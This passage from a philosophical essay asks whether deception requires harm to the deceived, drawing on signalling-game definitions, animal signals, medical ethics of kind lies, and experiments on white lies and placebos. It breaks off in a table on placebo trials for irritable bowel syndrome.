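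But materiality differs from harm. The Commission's 1983 policy statement counts consumers as injured if they would have chosen differently without the deception, including a buyer whom a false claim leads to a product that suits him better. In 1994 a US appeals court sided with the Commission against the seller of a baldness remedy, and held that a seller may not advertise a product as effective if it works only because customers believe in it. So the Commission's practice supports fitting a definition to a purpose, but not the further idea that a receiver who ends up better off has not been deceived.

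The main dispute over method is how much weight to give ordinary judgements about what counts as deception. Artiga and Paternotte rely on these judgements when they appeal to white lies, as do Fallis and Lewis. Birch also rejects the clause, but he holds that a science needs some reason to borrow an everyday word and can then use it in its own way, as biologists do with "altruism".

Birch gives some weight to examples. He criticises Fallis and Lewis's 2017 definition for excluding the *Photuris* firefly, because biologists regard the firefly as a central case and a term made for biologists ought to fit the cases they made it for. White lies are not a central case in the study of animal behaviour, so he can treat them differently without inconsistency.

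Human cases do matter to theories that are meant to cover people, like Artiga and Paternotte's and Fallis and Lewis's. Such a theory cannot dismiss the most common form of kind deception as a quirk of English. Someone who keeps the clause can therefore use Birch's reply only by giving up the aim of covering people, which many biologists would not mind, and accepting that a definition built for fireflies and drongos leaves open whether the tutor deceived her student.

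Birch's own objection is that the clause steers researchers away from cooperative cases, because a definition guides what they look for. Under definitions like Skyrms's, a biologist looks for misleading or misused signals and then checks that the sender gains and the receiver loses. Birch thinks researchers who do come across a misled receiver that gains will describe the case in other terms and miss its resemblance to ordinary deception. He says this consideration is not decisive.

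The objection that the harm clause leads biologists to overlook beneficial deception seems fairly weak against the clause alone. A biologist who finds that the receiver gains has already found the misleading signal, and can report it without calling it deception, as Raihani and Ridley did with the purr. But it took Birch, who was looking for cooperative deception, to connect the purr with the firefly and ask why such cases are so rare. That question would be harder to ask if the definition excluded cases where the receiver gains. The objection would be stronger if biologists who used broader definitions had found many more examples, but they don't seem to have done so.

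### Weak and strong deception

Skyrms uses "strong" for deception that meets the harm clause and "weak" for deception that need not meet it. This looks like an easy way to settle the dispute, since nobody would have to give up the word "deception" and field researchers would report which kind they had found.

Skyrms's own baseline is how well the receiver would do with the full truth. No receiver can do better than that, so distinguishing weak from strong deception hardly changes anything. The only signals that would be weakly but not strongly deceptive are those where the receiver breaks even, as the predators of twig-like insects may. The fledgling and the student would count as weakly but not strongly deceived only under a different comparison, perhaps with silence, or with what the receiver would really have done with the truth. Skyrms's remark that not much depends on the clause is therefore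 true of his own definition, perhaps more so than he intended.

If we change the baseline, the terms "weak" and "strong" deception do separate receivers who gain from receivers who lose, and they would be a reasonable convention for anyone who wants to keep track of both. But weak deception still requires that the sender benefit, so a tutor who gains nothing is outside both categories. The words also suggest a difference of degree, when a signal that shifts the receiver's probabilities enormously and helps him would be "weak" and one that shifts them slightly and hurts him would be "strong". Calling the two kinds harmless and harmful deception would avoid the confusion, although it gives up the idea that harm is part of what deception is.

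### Fair arrangements that meet the conditions

If the clause is supposed to mark exploitation, it should not apply where nobody is exploited. Martínez argues that it does. He borrows a tool from the engineering of communication channels, in which one measures the distortion of a message, meaning how bad it is for the user that the channel turned this input into that output. For a payoff p, the distortion is

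(highest payoff − p) / (highest payoff − lowest payoff),

so that 0 is the best outcome and 1 the worst. Senders and receivers with different payoffs have different distortion measures, and their task is to find a code that keeps both low.

In the game with the three types of female, the females' best code gives them an average distortion of 0 and the males 0.133. The males' best code gives them 0 and the females 0.533. Along the line between these two points, neither side can do better unless the other does worse. Martínez picks out several points on the line that a fair-minded designer might choose, including the halfway point described earlier, the point where both sides have 0.107, and the point closest to zero distortion for both, where the females have 0.017 and the males 0.130. All of them can involve signals that meet Skyrms's conditions for deception, including the harm clause. The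 females' best code, which Skyrms used as his example of deception, is very close to the last of these points, and the males' distortion is only 2.5% higher than it is there.

Martínez adds that another equilibrium mirrors the females' best code. Terrestrial females send one signal and the other two types share a second, and the males respond to the first with dry land and to the second with water. This is the males' best code, and the females do badly under it because the males never take anyone to the beach. Martínez argues that if females manipulate males by withholding information in the first case, then males manipulate females by withholding an act in the second. He thinks Skyrms's definition captures an important part of what we mean by deception, but he rejects the inference from "deceptive" to "exploited".

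Defenders of the clause can answer Martínez's objection by adopting Shea and colleagues' baseline, under which the male at the beach is not harmed. This works only if harm is measured by average payoffs, because when the female is Amphibious, he would have done better on that occasion without a signal. The reply also gives up Skyrms's version of the clause, so Martínez's objection to Skyrms's definition still holds.

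In *Comment on "Deception as Cooperation"* (2021), Zack Davis, a blogger who writes about language and deception, imagines a public health agency that advises people not to buy face masks during a pandemic, because panic buying would leave too few for doctors. The advice is dishonest if we treat it as a statement about how to avoid infection. But if we think of sender and receiver only as a channel that turns states of the world into acts, the agency is choosing the signal that produces the best acts, and there is nothing to object to. Davis concludes that the theory has left something out. He accepts that agents with different interests will draw their shared categories strategically, but he distinguishes maps that reflect the parts of the world that matter to a decision from maps designed to control other people's decisions.

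Davis distinguishes signals by their purpose, and a map of the second sort might still leave its users better off. One commenter on the post added harm back into the definition. The commenter described lying as sending signals that get others to act for your interests and against their own, and said this leads them to stop cooperating in later rounds. An agency caught giving such advice would have less influence the next time it had something important to say.

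The mask case raises a difficulty for a harm clause that does not appear in the two-player games, because the agency has millions of receivers. Someone who goes without a mask on the agency's advice runs a higher risk of infection, but may also be more likely to find a healthy doctor if she needs one. Some people who follow the advice will be better off and others will not. If deception requires harm to the receiver, the agency has deceived only those who ended up worse off, even though it told everyone the same thing at the same time.

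## Whether a benefit to the deceived removes the deception or only excuses it

Most people would say the agency deceived everyone who believed its advice, and would then argue about whether the mask shortage justified it. They would probably say the same of the tutor and the doctor. On this view, the benefit to the student and the patient affects whether the deception was wrong, not whether it happened.

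Anyone who calls the doctor's act justified deception accepts that it is deception. Since the three claims cannot all be true, they must reject one of the other two. Either deception doesn't require harm to the receiver, or the patient suffered some harm, which the relief of his pain outweighed.

A surgeon who removes an appendix wounds the patient, and the wound is still a harm in one respect even though the patient is far better off overall. If deceiving someone is like this, kind falsehoods can satisfy a definition of deception that requires only harm in one respect. But anyone who defends this definition has to say what the harm is. It must be present in kind falsehoods, or the definition will still exclude them, and it must be absent from some misleading signals, or the harm requirement will exclude nothing.

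A false diagnosis is a good test case. A man asks his doctor what is wrong with him. She knows he has incurable cancer but tells him it is an ulcer, because she expects the truth to crush him. He dies eight months later, and those months are more cheerful than they would otherwise have been.

### A false belief as the harm

Perhaps being wrong about his own illness is itself bad for the man. Alexander and Sherwin (2003), in *Deception in Morality and Law*, describe a view on which a false belief gives the victim of a lie grounds for complaint even if it has no other effects.

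The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people floating in a tank any experiences they wanted, and many people who hear about it say they wouldn't plug in. If they are right, a life can go worse because things are not as they seem. In that case, a dying man who spends his last winter planning a summer holiday, because he has been deceived about how long he has to live, has lost something even if he enjoys the planning.

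We could include this loss in the payoffs. In the earlier example, the tutor's falsehood leaves the student 2 better off than the truth would. If being wrong is in itself a loss of 1 to her, she is still 1 better off overall, and if it is a loss of 3, she is 1 worse off. Either way, being wrong harms her in one respect.

But if a false belief always does its holder some harm, then every signal that misleads a receiver harms him. A doctor who misreads a scan and sincerely says "ulcer" gives the man the same false belief as a lie would, and so does him the same harm. Requiring harm as well as a misleading signal would then not change which cases count as deception.

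Kant made a similar point about lying in *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives* (1797), although he had a different injury in mind. Jurists defined a lie as a false statement that injures someone else. Kant replied that the definition doesn't need the injury condition, because every lie meets it. A lie, he wrote, "always injures another; if not another individual, yet mankind generally". He argued that lies make people less ready to believe declarations, and that all rights based on contracts depend on declarations.

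A defender of the harm clause might say that only false beliefs about important matters do harm. The clause would then exclude the wrong cases. A host who passes off a shop-bought cake as homemade would count as deceiving only the guests who care about cakes.

### Loss of control as the harm

The lie also leaves the man with less say over the rest of his life. Had he known the truth, he might have visited a brother he had quarrelled with. The philosopher Sissela Bok writes in *Lying* (1978) that people who discover they were lied to about an important matter see that the lie kept them from choosing on the best information available. Stokke quotes her in *Paternalistic Lying and Deception* and notes that some philosophers count interfering with a person's autonomy as harming that person.

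This loss is real for people, but it is harder to find in some cases than in others. In one of Stokke's examples, the police tell a woman that her husband died instantly in a car crash, when his death was painful and horrible. No decision she has to make depends on how he died. Stokke suggests that the lie may still reduce her control over her own life by distorting her picture of it. Gerald Dworkin, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, is less sure that false information takes autonomy away. He says that if someone chooses a medicine based on inaccurate information and it doesn't cure him, it isn't obvious that the choice was not autonomous.

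A doctor who misreads a scan takes away as much of the patient's control as one who lies about it, if control means having accurate information to choose with. If control means that nobody else is directing the patient's choices, only the lying doctor takes it away, so this kind of loss does distinguish deception from error. But it occurs only when someone tries to influence another person by misleading him, and the traditional definition already covers that by requiring an intention.

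Loss of control applies to animals no better than intention does. In a signalling game, a fledgling babbler that ends up next to an adult and away from a predator gets the same payoff whether the adult lured it there or it wandered over by itself. To include a loss of control, the payoffs would have to depend on why the sender signalled, and there is no reason to think that this affects a fledgling's survival.

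In *Lying To Our Children*, Millum (2024) describes a mother, Amy Kind, who sprays her five-year-old son's bedroom with air freshener that she calls Bad Dream Spray, and his regular nightmares have stopped. Millum argues that worries about autonomy matter less with young children than with adults, although lying to one's child is a relatively serious breach of trust because the relationship is so close. If loss of control were part of what makes an act deception, Kind would hardly be deceiving her son now, but she would be deceiving him if she told him the same thing when he was fifteen. It seems more natural to say that she is deceiving him now, and that this takes little control from him.

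### Lost trust as the harm

As Dalrymple (2011) recounts in *Paternalistic over-ride*, Augustine considered a case much like the false diagnosis, in which people hide from a very ill man that his son has died because they think the truth would harm him. Augustine sympathised with the motive but forbade the lie, partly because scripture forbids lying and partly because lying for good causes would spread and make it harder for people to trust one another. Mill also thought that lies damage the trust on which human happiness depends. The philosopher G. J. Warnock, whom Alexander and Sherwin quote, held that the damage comes from people's suspicion that others may be planting false beliefs in them, not from the beliefs themselves.

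A deception usually causes suspicion only if someone discovers it, and the man with cancer dies without learning that his doctor deceived him. If a nurse tells his widow, she may stop believing doctors, but a harm clause requires harm to the receiver, who was her husband. If the nurse tells him, he may spend his last weeks doubting everything his doctor says, even what is true. Under a harm clause, whether the doctor deceived him in March would then depend on whether the nurse told him in May. A defender of the clause could count the risk of discovery as the harm, but then a skilful liar would be less of a deceiver than a clumsy one, because he is less likely to be caught.

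Lost trust also depends on repetition. As with the exaggerated alarms, the damage comes from the policy, so a harm clause applied to one signal at a time will not capture it.

Discovering a lie doesn't always destroy trust. Millum imagines someone about to have a job interview who asks a friend whether he looks nervous. The friend thinks he does but says nobody could tell. If the candidate trusts his friend to say what he needs to hear at such moments, the lie may not betray that trust, and may even strengthen it. Other people trust their friends to tell them the truth and would feel betrayed by the same lie.

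### Wronging someone without harming him

If the man with cancer could complain, his complaint might not depend on having ended up worse off. The legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein imagines a stranger who lets himself into your house while you are out, naps on your bed and leaves no trace. You have lost nothing, but he had no right to be there. The law treats surgery similarly. In 1905 the Minnesota Supreme Court ruled that a patient could sue a surgeon for assault because he had operated, skilfully and successfully, on her left ear when she had agreed only to surgery on the right. A benefit is not enough to justify an operation if the patient could have agreed to it and didn't, and the man has not agreed to anything.

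Kant separates harm from wrong in "On a Supposed Right to Lie from Philanthropy," his reply to the French writer Benjamin Constant. Constant held that we owe the truth only to those who have a right to it, and that a murderer looking for his victim has no such right. Kant says that if you truthfully tell the murderer that the man is in your house, you may harm the man, but only by accident, and you don't wrong him. If you lie, you don't wrong the murderer, who is unjustly forcing you to answer, but you do wrong mankind.

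This fits the sick man rather badly, since he seems to have a complaint of his own and not just one that everybody shares. Christine Korsgaard bases his complaint on another part of Kant's ethics, the principle that we must treat people as ends and never merely as means. According to Alexander and Sherwin, she argues that nobody can knowingly assent to being deceived. The doctor has therefore treated the man in a way he had no chance to accept or refuse, whatever the effect on his mood.

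A defender of the harm clause might therefore replace "harm" with "wrong", so that deception requires wronging the receiver. The seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius did something like this for lying. According to James Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), Grotius thought that a lie in the strict sense violates the hearer's right to judge for himself. On this view, someone who comforts a sick friend with a falsehood doesn't lie, because we can presume that the friend would give up that right in return for the benefit. Mahon reports two objections to definitions of this kind. They are too narrow, since one can surely lie to a would-be murderer, and too lax, because they let people escape blame by saying that they didn't lie.

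Grotius was defining lying. His sick friend still comes to believe something false because someone wanted him to, which is deception in the ordinary sense. Requiring a wrong in the definition of deception also seems to get things backwards. If we ask how the doctor wronged her patient, the obvious answer is that she deceived him, so we need to know what deception is first. The requirement would also exclude the deceptive signals of fireflies, which don't wrong anybody.

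Mahon lists seven definitions of deceiving, and none of them mentions harm. The simplest is the traditional one, intentionally causing a false belief. Others also cover keeping an old false belief alive, or require the deceiver to supply misleading evidence, which rules out planting the belief by brain surgery. Some include making a person lose a true belief or preventing him from getting one, some include omissions, and the last does not require intention. None of the objections that led from one definition to the next concerns harm. Mahon describes white lies as harmless and intentionally deceptive.

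Suppose the doctor says nothing about the cancer, and the man never forms any view about what is wrong with him. She then deceives him only on the broader definitions, which count keeping someone ignorant as deception. Whether she deceived him depends on what he believed and what she did to bring that about, not on how cheerful he was.

### What moral theories say about the diagnosis

For Kant, the doctor who says "ulcer" does wrong however much good results, and she is also responsible for any bad consequences, even unforeseen ones. If the man lends his savings to a friend because he expects to live for years, and this leaves his family short of money, Kant would hold her responsible. If she had told the truth and he had despaired, Kant would not blame her. Kant's rule covers statements that a person cannot avoid making, so it may not cover a doctor who manages to change the subject.

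Mill wanted a general rule against lying with a few well-defined exceptions, including concealing bad news from a sick person. The philosopher R. M. Hare, who also judged acts by their consequences, was warier. Stokke reports that Hare thought people easily persuade themselves that a lie does a lot of good and little harm, when the indirect harm is much greater than the good.

Thomas Carson's *Lying and Deception* (2010) makes harm part of a moral rule. He uses a version of the golden rule to argue for a presumption against harmful lying and deception that is at least as strong as the one utilitarians accept. Under the golden rule, the doctor would have to be willing for her own doctor to lie to her in the same circumstances. But the definitions of deceiving that Mahon takes from Carson don't mention harm. Carson can therefore say that an act was deception but did no harm, so the presumption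 doesn't apply. Someone whose definition requires harm can't call a harmless act deception without contradiction.

Bok is stricter than Mill but doesn't forbid every lie. As Alexander and Sherwin summarise her view, a lie is acceptable only if the liar has exhausted the alternatives and could justify the lie publicly, so that reasonable people affected by it would accept it as legitimate. The doctor would probably fail the first condition, because she could have asked the man how much he wanted to know.

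Bok also replies to three common reasons for hiding a diagnosis: that patients can't understand the truth, don't want it, or would suffer from it. According to *Rights, Truth and Consent*, class notes from Queensborough Community College, she answers that understanding depends on how the doctor explains the diagnosis, and that most patients say they want to know. She also argues that the truth often does much less harm than doctors expect, because their estimates come more from their own fears than from how patients have behaved, and that a patient may be willing to accept a harm that the doctor is not. These replies mostly challenge the claim that the misled patient comes to no harm, and leave open whether deception must be harmful by definition.

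In *Can deceiving patients be morally acceptable?* (2007), the medical ethicist Daniel Sokol lists questions for doctors who are considering deceiving a patient. The first is whether the proposed act is deceptive, and the second is whether the doctor can justify it. Sokol advises answering yes to the first question even when in doubt, because what people think of an act may affect whether they see it as deception. If the definition of deception required harm, a doctor convinced that a falsehood would help the patient could answer no to the first question and never reach the second. This is a good practical reason to leave harm out of the definition, at least where people are judging their own conduct.

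### Consent, thanks and who judges the benefit

Suppose the man had told his doctor in advance, "If it's something you can't treat, just tell me it's nothing serious." Before the tests, he thinks there is a 0.3 chance that he has something incurable. If he had made no such request and thought his doctor completely honest, hearing "nothing serious" would lower his estimate to 0. But a doctor who has agreed to his request will say "nothing serious" whether he has an incurable disease or nothing much, so if he remembers their agreement, his estimate stays at 0.3. Her words don't mislead him, because the arrangement he consented to makes them uninformative. Similarly, if researchers tell the volunteers in a drug trial that half of them will get an inert pill, without saying which half, giving them the pill deceives nobody.

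Someone who has consented to being deceived can still be deceived if the consent was vague or he has forgotten it. For example, the man may have said years ago that he would never want to know, and no longer remember saying so. When the doctor tells him he has an ulcer, she misleads him as much as she would mislead anyone else, but his earlier wish may mean that she doesn't wrong him. Her lie also isn't paternalistic by Dworkin's definition, which requires acting without the person's consent. Presumed consent, which Grotius relied on in the case of the sick friend, is much weaker, because almost any well-meaning liar can presume it.

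Approval can also come afterwards. Suppose the cancer unexpectedly disappears, the man learns the truth, and he thanks the doctor for hiding it from him. His thanks are good evidence that he thinks he is better off, and perhaps that he forgives her. But he is thanking her for deceiving him, so his approval can hardly show that she didn't.

Approval of this kind is also a poor guide to what patients in general would say, because many never find out that they were deceived. A reply to Sokol's article on the *British Medical Journal*'s website points out that a lie seems more harmless to the doctor who tells it than to the patient. The reply also objects that Sokol wants doctors to keep patients from discovering the deception. A doctor who succeeds in this can go on believing that her patients would have approved.

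People also disagree about who should judge the benefit. The doctor Mack Lipkin, in *On Telling Patients the Truth*, thinks good physicians can usually work out what a patient prefers and needs. But one argument for informed consent, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* traces to Mill, is that patients are typically the best judges of their own good and care about it far more than their doctors do. *Internal and External Paternalism* distinguishes benefits by the patient's own values from benefits by a standard wholly external to them. The man's doctor counts the eight cheerful months as a gain, but the man might have given up most of that cheerfulness for the chance to say goodbye to his children.

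As Dworkin points out, whether interference can make a person better off is partly a question of values, because making his own decisions may be part of what is good for him. Requiring harm brings this dispute into the definition of deception. Two people could agree on what the doctor said, what the man believed and everything that happened afterwards, and still disagree about whether she deceived him, because they have different ideas of what makes a life go well.

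### Harm as a feature of the kind of act

Someone who defines deception partly by harm doesn't have to show harm in every case. People need a word for deception largely because misleading signals tend to harm them, and they use the word to identify whom to be careful of. The harm requirement could therefore apply to kinds of act, so that an act would be deceptive only if it belonged to a kind that tends to leave receivers worse off. We use the word "poisonous" in this way. Foxglove is poisonous, even though doctors use a drug made from it to treat heart failure.

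The best version of the harm clause for human cases is probably one that asks whether a kind of lie tends to cause harm. The doctor's lie then counts as deception because lying to patients about their illnesses tends to harm them, even though her patient did well. Whether the nurse talked in May doesn't matter either.

But the doctor's lie belongs to many kinds. Lies to patients may tend to do harm, while comforting lies to dying patients who will never find out may not. A doctor who wants to defend herself will choose the narrower description. The clause would need a rule for choosing the right kind, and it is hard to think of one that doesn't already assume which cases are deception.

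Harm could also be the reason we have the category of deception without being required in every case. Speed limits exist because fast driving kills people, but a driver who gets home safely at twice the limit has still broken the law. Similarly, Artiga and Paternotte's account of deception predicts that receivers will mostly lose but doesn't require that they do. A defender of the harm requirement could reply that a speed limit far below any dangerous speed would be a bad law, and that a definition of deception should also stay fairly close to harmful cases. This is a reason not to count every ambiguous signal as deception, but a definition can exclude those signals without requiring that each deceived receiver be harmed.

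A harm clause that applies to kinds of falsehood, rather than to single cases, also has trouble with kinds that regularly help. The babblers' purr after an alarm seems to usually benefit fledglings, so the clause would not count it as deceptive. Nor would it count placebos and white lies if they usually leave people better off. If they usually leave people worse off, the clause would count them as deception even in the cases where the receiver gained.

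## White lies and placebos: what experiments found

White lies and placebos are the usual examples of falsehoods that help people, and researchers have tested both with real money or real pain at stake. Someone who does well after hearing a falsehood might have done just as well with the truth, so to find out whether the falsehood helped, we have to compare people who heard it with similar people who heard the truth or nothing.

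### Lies that pay the listener

The classification of lies that Artiga and Paternotte extended to other species comes from an experiment in *White Lies* (Erat and Gneezy, 2012). Erat and Gneezy call a lie white if it helps the listener and black if it hurts the listener. A white lie that also helps the liar is a Pareto white lie, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who is known for the idea of a change that makes nobody worse off.

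In their game, a sender learns the result of a die roll and sends the receiver a message naming the number, which she can falsify. The receiver then picks a number from 1 to 6. If he picks the number rolled, each of them gets $20. If he picks any other number, their payoffs change by amounts that only the sender knows. A receiver who believes a false message picks a wrong number, so a sender who expects him to believe her can choose his payoff as well as her own.

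Cartwright, Xue and Brown (2020), in *Are People Willing to Tell Pareto White Lies?*, report the share of senders who lied in each version of the experiment. Each version had about a hundred senders.

| Type of lie | Change for the sender | Change for the receiver | Senders who lied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto white lie, large gain for the sender | +$10 | +$10 | 65% |
| Pareto white lie, small gain for the sender | +$1 | +$10 | 49% |
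| Altruistic white lie | −$1 | +$10 | 33% |
| Lie that affects only the sender | +$10 | 0 | 52% |
| Selfish black lie | +$1 | −$5 | 37% |

In Erat and Gneezy's experiment, a third of senders told a lie that lost them a dollar and gave a stranger ten more. The experimenters paid only one participant in twenty, so the lie lost the sender only about five cents on average. More surprisingly, 35% of senders told the truth when a lie would have given both parties another $10. Erat and Gneezy concluded that many people dislike lying, whatever its results.

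Vanberg (2017), in *Who never tells a lie?*, repeated this version in Heidelberg with 106 senders. Thirty-two told the truth, nearly the same share as before. But when Vanberg asked what they thought the receiver would do, 24 of the 32 expected him not to pick the number they had named. Of those 24, 19 said they had chosen their message to get the highest payoff, so they had told the truth hoping the receiver would disbelieve it. Vanberg estimates that only 6% to 16% of senders avoided a helpful lie because it was a lie. FORRT's *White Lies*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records the outcome as "statistically successful but flawed". That seems fair, since Vanberg found a similar rate of truth-telling but undermined the original explanation for it.

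The harm clause concerns the receiver's payoff. In the version where a lie brings each party $10 more, a receiver who believes the truth gets $20 and one who believes a lie gets $30. If the sender had said nothing and the receiver had picked at random, he would have picked a wrong number five times in six and averaged $28.33. The lie leaves him $10 better off than the truth, but only $1.67 better off than silence. If he had known both the roll and the payoffs, he would have picked a wrong number and got $30. The lie helps him only because the rules let the sender tell him about the roll but not the payoffs.

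Vanberg also ran a version in which both players knew that they would always get the same amount, but only the sender knew whether a right or a wrong guess paid more. All 36 participants lied whenever a wrong guess paid more. It is unclear whether these lies misled anybody. Suppose the receiver thinks that right and wrong guesses are equally likely to pay more, and that the sender names the true number when a right guess pays more and one of the other five at random when a wrong guess does. When he hears "4", he should put a probability of 1/2 on 4 and 1/10 on each other number. If the roll was 2, his probability for 2 has fallen from 1/6 to 1/10, so the message has misled him about the die. But he only needs to know which number to pick, and between these two players "the number rolled was 4" amounts to "pick 4", which is good advice. The babblers' purr raises the same doubt if it means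 only "come here".

In many other experiments on Pareto white lies, the person who gains is not the person misled. Cartwright and colleagues had students in Britain and China guess the results of ten coin tosses. Other students then tossed the coins in private and recorded how many guesses were right, and in one version both students earned money for each guess recorded as right. The recorded scores averaged 5.8 in Britain and 6.1 in China, compared with the 5 expected from honest marking, and nobody claimed all ten. A marker who adds a point helps the guesser by misleading the experimenters, who lose money. These experiments measure how willing people are to lie for one another, not whether anyone gains from holding a false belief.

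### Trust in a kind liar

Receivers in Erat and Gneezy's game never learned what the sender had known, but those in Levine and Schweitzer's *Prosocial lies* (2015) did. Each of the 121 online participants received a message about whether a coin had landed on heads or tails. The message was false for about half of them, and 89% of all participants picked the side it named. They then learned that an honest message would normally give the sender $2 and the receiver nothing, while a false one would give the sender $1.75 and the receiver $1.

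Next, each participant could keep a dollar or pass it to the same sender. A passed dollar would grow to three, and the sender could keep all three or return half. Of the participants whose sender had lied, 56% passed the dollar, against 32% of those whose sender had told the truth. They may have been returning a favour, but the pattern also held among 257 people who only learned how the sender had treated someone else. In that group, 39% passed money to liars and 21% to truth-tellers.

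Honest senders in this design are also selfish, so Levine and Schweitzer separated the two traits in a further study with 974 participants. Of these, 69% passed money to senders who had acted generously, 47% to senders whose choice they didn't know, and 25% to selfish ones. Whether the generous or selfish senders had lied did not significantly affect how many participants passed them money. Participants reported less trust in selfish liars than in selfish people who were honest, but no such difference between generous liars and generous people who were honest.

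Passing money to someone tests whether you think she means you well, not whether you would believe her. To measure belief, Levine and Schweitzer devised a game in which one player makes a claim, for instance that a jar holds an odd number of cents, and the other either relies on it or pays to check. In their pilot study, relying on a true claim earned $1.50, relying on a false one earned nothing, and checking earned $1 either way. On average, relying therefore earns more than checking only if the claim has more than a two-in-three chance of being true. Helpful lies reduced this kind of trust.

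The second result matters more for the tutor. If the student finds out that her tutor's "no" was a white lie, she may like the tutor more but learn less from the tutor's later comments on her work, because she won't be able to tell honest praise from false reassurance.

### Guessing what someone wants to hear

Levine and Schweitzer's liars could be sure of helping, since everyone prefers a dollar to nothing, but the tutor can't be so sure. In *Paternalistic lies*, Lupoli, Levine and Greenberg (2018) reported seven studies with 2,260 participants. They found that people appreciated lies that plainly benefit the listener but penalised paternalistic lies, which rest on the liar's assumptions about what is best for the listener.

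Lupoli's dissertation, *A Theoretical and Empirical Investigation of Prosocial Lying* (2018), describes the seven studies in detail. Five again used a coin and a message, but the supposed sender had nothing to gain by lying. Participants thought the sender was a person, but it was a computer. The other two studies used written stories. In the first study, with 192 participants, the lie gave some of them two lottery tickets instead of one. For others, it replaced a 50% chance of $1 with a 25% chance of $2.25, or the reverse. People in a pilot study had liked these two gambles equally. Participants then rated the sender's moral character from 1 to 7.

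| What the lie changed | Sender who lied | Sender who told the truth |
|---|---|---|
| One ticket became two | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| One gamble became another | 3.6 | 4.9 |

The small advantage for liars in the first row could be chance, and it was even smaller in a later study with 534 people. The penalty in the second row was large and appeared in other versions, such as one where the lie determined whether participants might win a gift card for McDonald's or Whole Foods. In the later study, participants judged that paternalistic liars hadn't been trying to do what was best for them, had violated their autonomy, and had misread their preferences. The third complaint is odd because the researchers varied which option came with the lie, and people who heard a lie tended to complain whichever option they got.

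One explanation is that people like an outcome less if someone has steered them into it. To test this, the researchers first asked 223 participants whether they would prefer $10 at once or $30 in three months, and 71% chose the $30. In the game that followed, the message alone decided which sum the participant had a chance to win. People who got the option they preferred rated their satisfaction at 5.7 out of 7, compared with 4.3 for the others. Average satisfaction was 4.7 among people who got their option through a lie and 5.5 among those who got it through the truth. The lie lowered satisfaction by about as much among people who got what they wanted as among people who didn't.

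Even so, participants who got their preferred option through a lie were slightly more satisfied than those who got the wrong option through the truth (5.3 against 4.8), though this difference too could be chance. The lie took away part of the benefit, but probably not all of it. Every participant learned of the lie before rating the outcome, so the experiment shows a loss of satisfaction only for lies that are discovered. A liar who is found out can repair some of the damage, but not all of it, by explaining that she meant well.

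A sender in this last study who lied to get everyone the $30 would have guessed wrong for 29% of them, even if she had known what the majority wanted. Outside experiments, liars often know the person better, but sympathy may make them overconfident. Another study in Lupoli's dissertation resembles the tutor's case. Participants rated an essay in private and then gave ratings to share with its writer. Those who felt more compassion for the writer inflated the shared ratings more. They also placed more importance on preventing emotional harm. That concern is a reason to lie, but it isn't evidence of whether the writer would have preferred the honest rating.

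Other research suggests that people overestimate the harm of honesty but also underestimate how acceptable listeners find kind lies. Levine and Cohen (2018), in *You can handle the truth*, found that people who tried to be honest in their daily conversations enjoyed them more and damaged their relationships less than others predicted. In a British survey of 2,331 cancer patients, *Information needs of patients with cancer* (Jenkins, Fallowfield and Saul, 2001), 87% wanted all the information available, good or bad. Levine, Hart, Moore and colleagues (2018), in *The surprising costs of silence*, found that speakers often thought it more ethical to leave out bad news than to tell a kind lie, while listeners often thought the opposite. Speakers focused on their own guilt at saying something false, while listeners focused on whether what they were told helped them.

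### Do people call a helpful lie deception?

Everyday usage would give some support to the harm requirement if ordinary speakers refused to call a helpful falsehood deceptive. In a study with 974 participants, Levine and Schweitzer asked people who had learned of the sender's choice to rate how deceptive it was, from 1 to 7.

| | The receiver stood to get $1 instead of nothing | The receiver stood to get nothing instead of $1 |
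|---|---|---|
| False message | 5.2 | 6.5 |
| True message | 1.5 | 2.8 |

Sending a false message adds about 3.7 points to its deceptiveness rating, whether or not it helps the receiver. Leaving the receiver with nothing adds about 1.3 points, whether the message is true or false. People therefore seem to treat harm as making a message more deceptive, but not as a requirement for deception. They also rate a true message as somewhat deceptive if it costs the receiver money. The harmful choices also paid the sender more, so participants may have been reacting to selfishness rather than harm.

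The rating combines answers on whether the sender's message was honest, whether she lied about the coin, and whether she deceived the other player. Participants tended to answer all three questions alike, so the 5.2 in the table is more likely to reflect judgments of both lying and deception than of lying alone. But a single question about deception would have been better evidence, because someone who fully agreed that the sender had lied but fully denied that she had deceived anyone would average exactly 5, which is close to the reported rating.

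Lupoli and his co-authors used a similar scale in their first study. Paternalistic lies scored 6.1 and lies that plainly helped scored 5.0, so a clear benefit again lowered the rating, but not to the level of an honest message. This difference did not fully explain why people judged the two kinds of liar differently.

People can regard an act as deception and still approve of it. *Community standards of deception* (Levine, 2022) found that people tend to accept deception, and to want it for themselves, when the truth would cause unnecessary harm, for example when it would hurt and the listener couldn't use it. The student whose deadline has passed is a similar case. The finding suggests that people treat a benefit to the listener mainly as a reason to excuse the deception.

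These experiments are a clear counterexample to a harm clause that compares the lie with the truthful message the sender could have sent. Receivers who believed the lie got more money than they would have got by believing the truth, and most people apparently regard such lies as deceptive. The example is artificial because the receiver doesn't know the payoffs. He also neither gains nor loses relative to Skyrms's baseline.

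Everyday white lies are a more doubtful counterexample to the harm requirement. The experimenters fixed the receiver's gain in dollars in advance, but a comforting remark has no set dollar value. None of these studies measured whether a student is better off when her tutor falsely reassures her than when he tells her the truth. They do show that liars often have to guess whether a lie will help, and that people value an outcome less when they learn that a lie produced it.

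### Pills with a true description

Placebo trials come closer to measuring a real benefit. A placebo is deceptive if a doctor gives a patient an inert pill as if it were medicine, and open-label if she tells him that it contains no active drug. The placebos in most drug trials are neither, because the patients have agreed not to know whether they are getting the drug. Such trials are double-blind if the staff who deal with the patients don't know either.

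In *Placebos without Deception* (2010), Kaptchuk and colleagues tested open-label placebos in a three-week trial of 80 people with irritable bowel syndrome, which causes abdominal pain and disturbed digestion without visible damage to the gut. One group took pills and the other didn't, but both had similar contact with the staff. The staff told the first group that the pills were inert, like sugar pills, and that placebos had improved such symptoms in clinical studies. At the end, 59% of the patients who took the pills reported adequate relief, compared with 35% of those who didn't.

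Lembo, Kelley, Nee and colleagues compared these two conditions with a double-blind placebo in a larger trial, *Open-label placebo vs double-blind placebo for irritable bowel syndrome* (2021). They followed 262 patients for six weeks and measured their symptoms on a 500-point scale, on which a fall of 50 points counts as a real improvement.

| Treatment | Average fall in severity |
|---|---|
| No pills | 52 |
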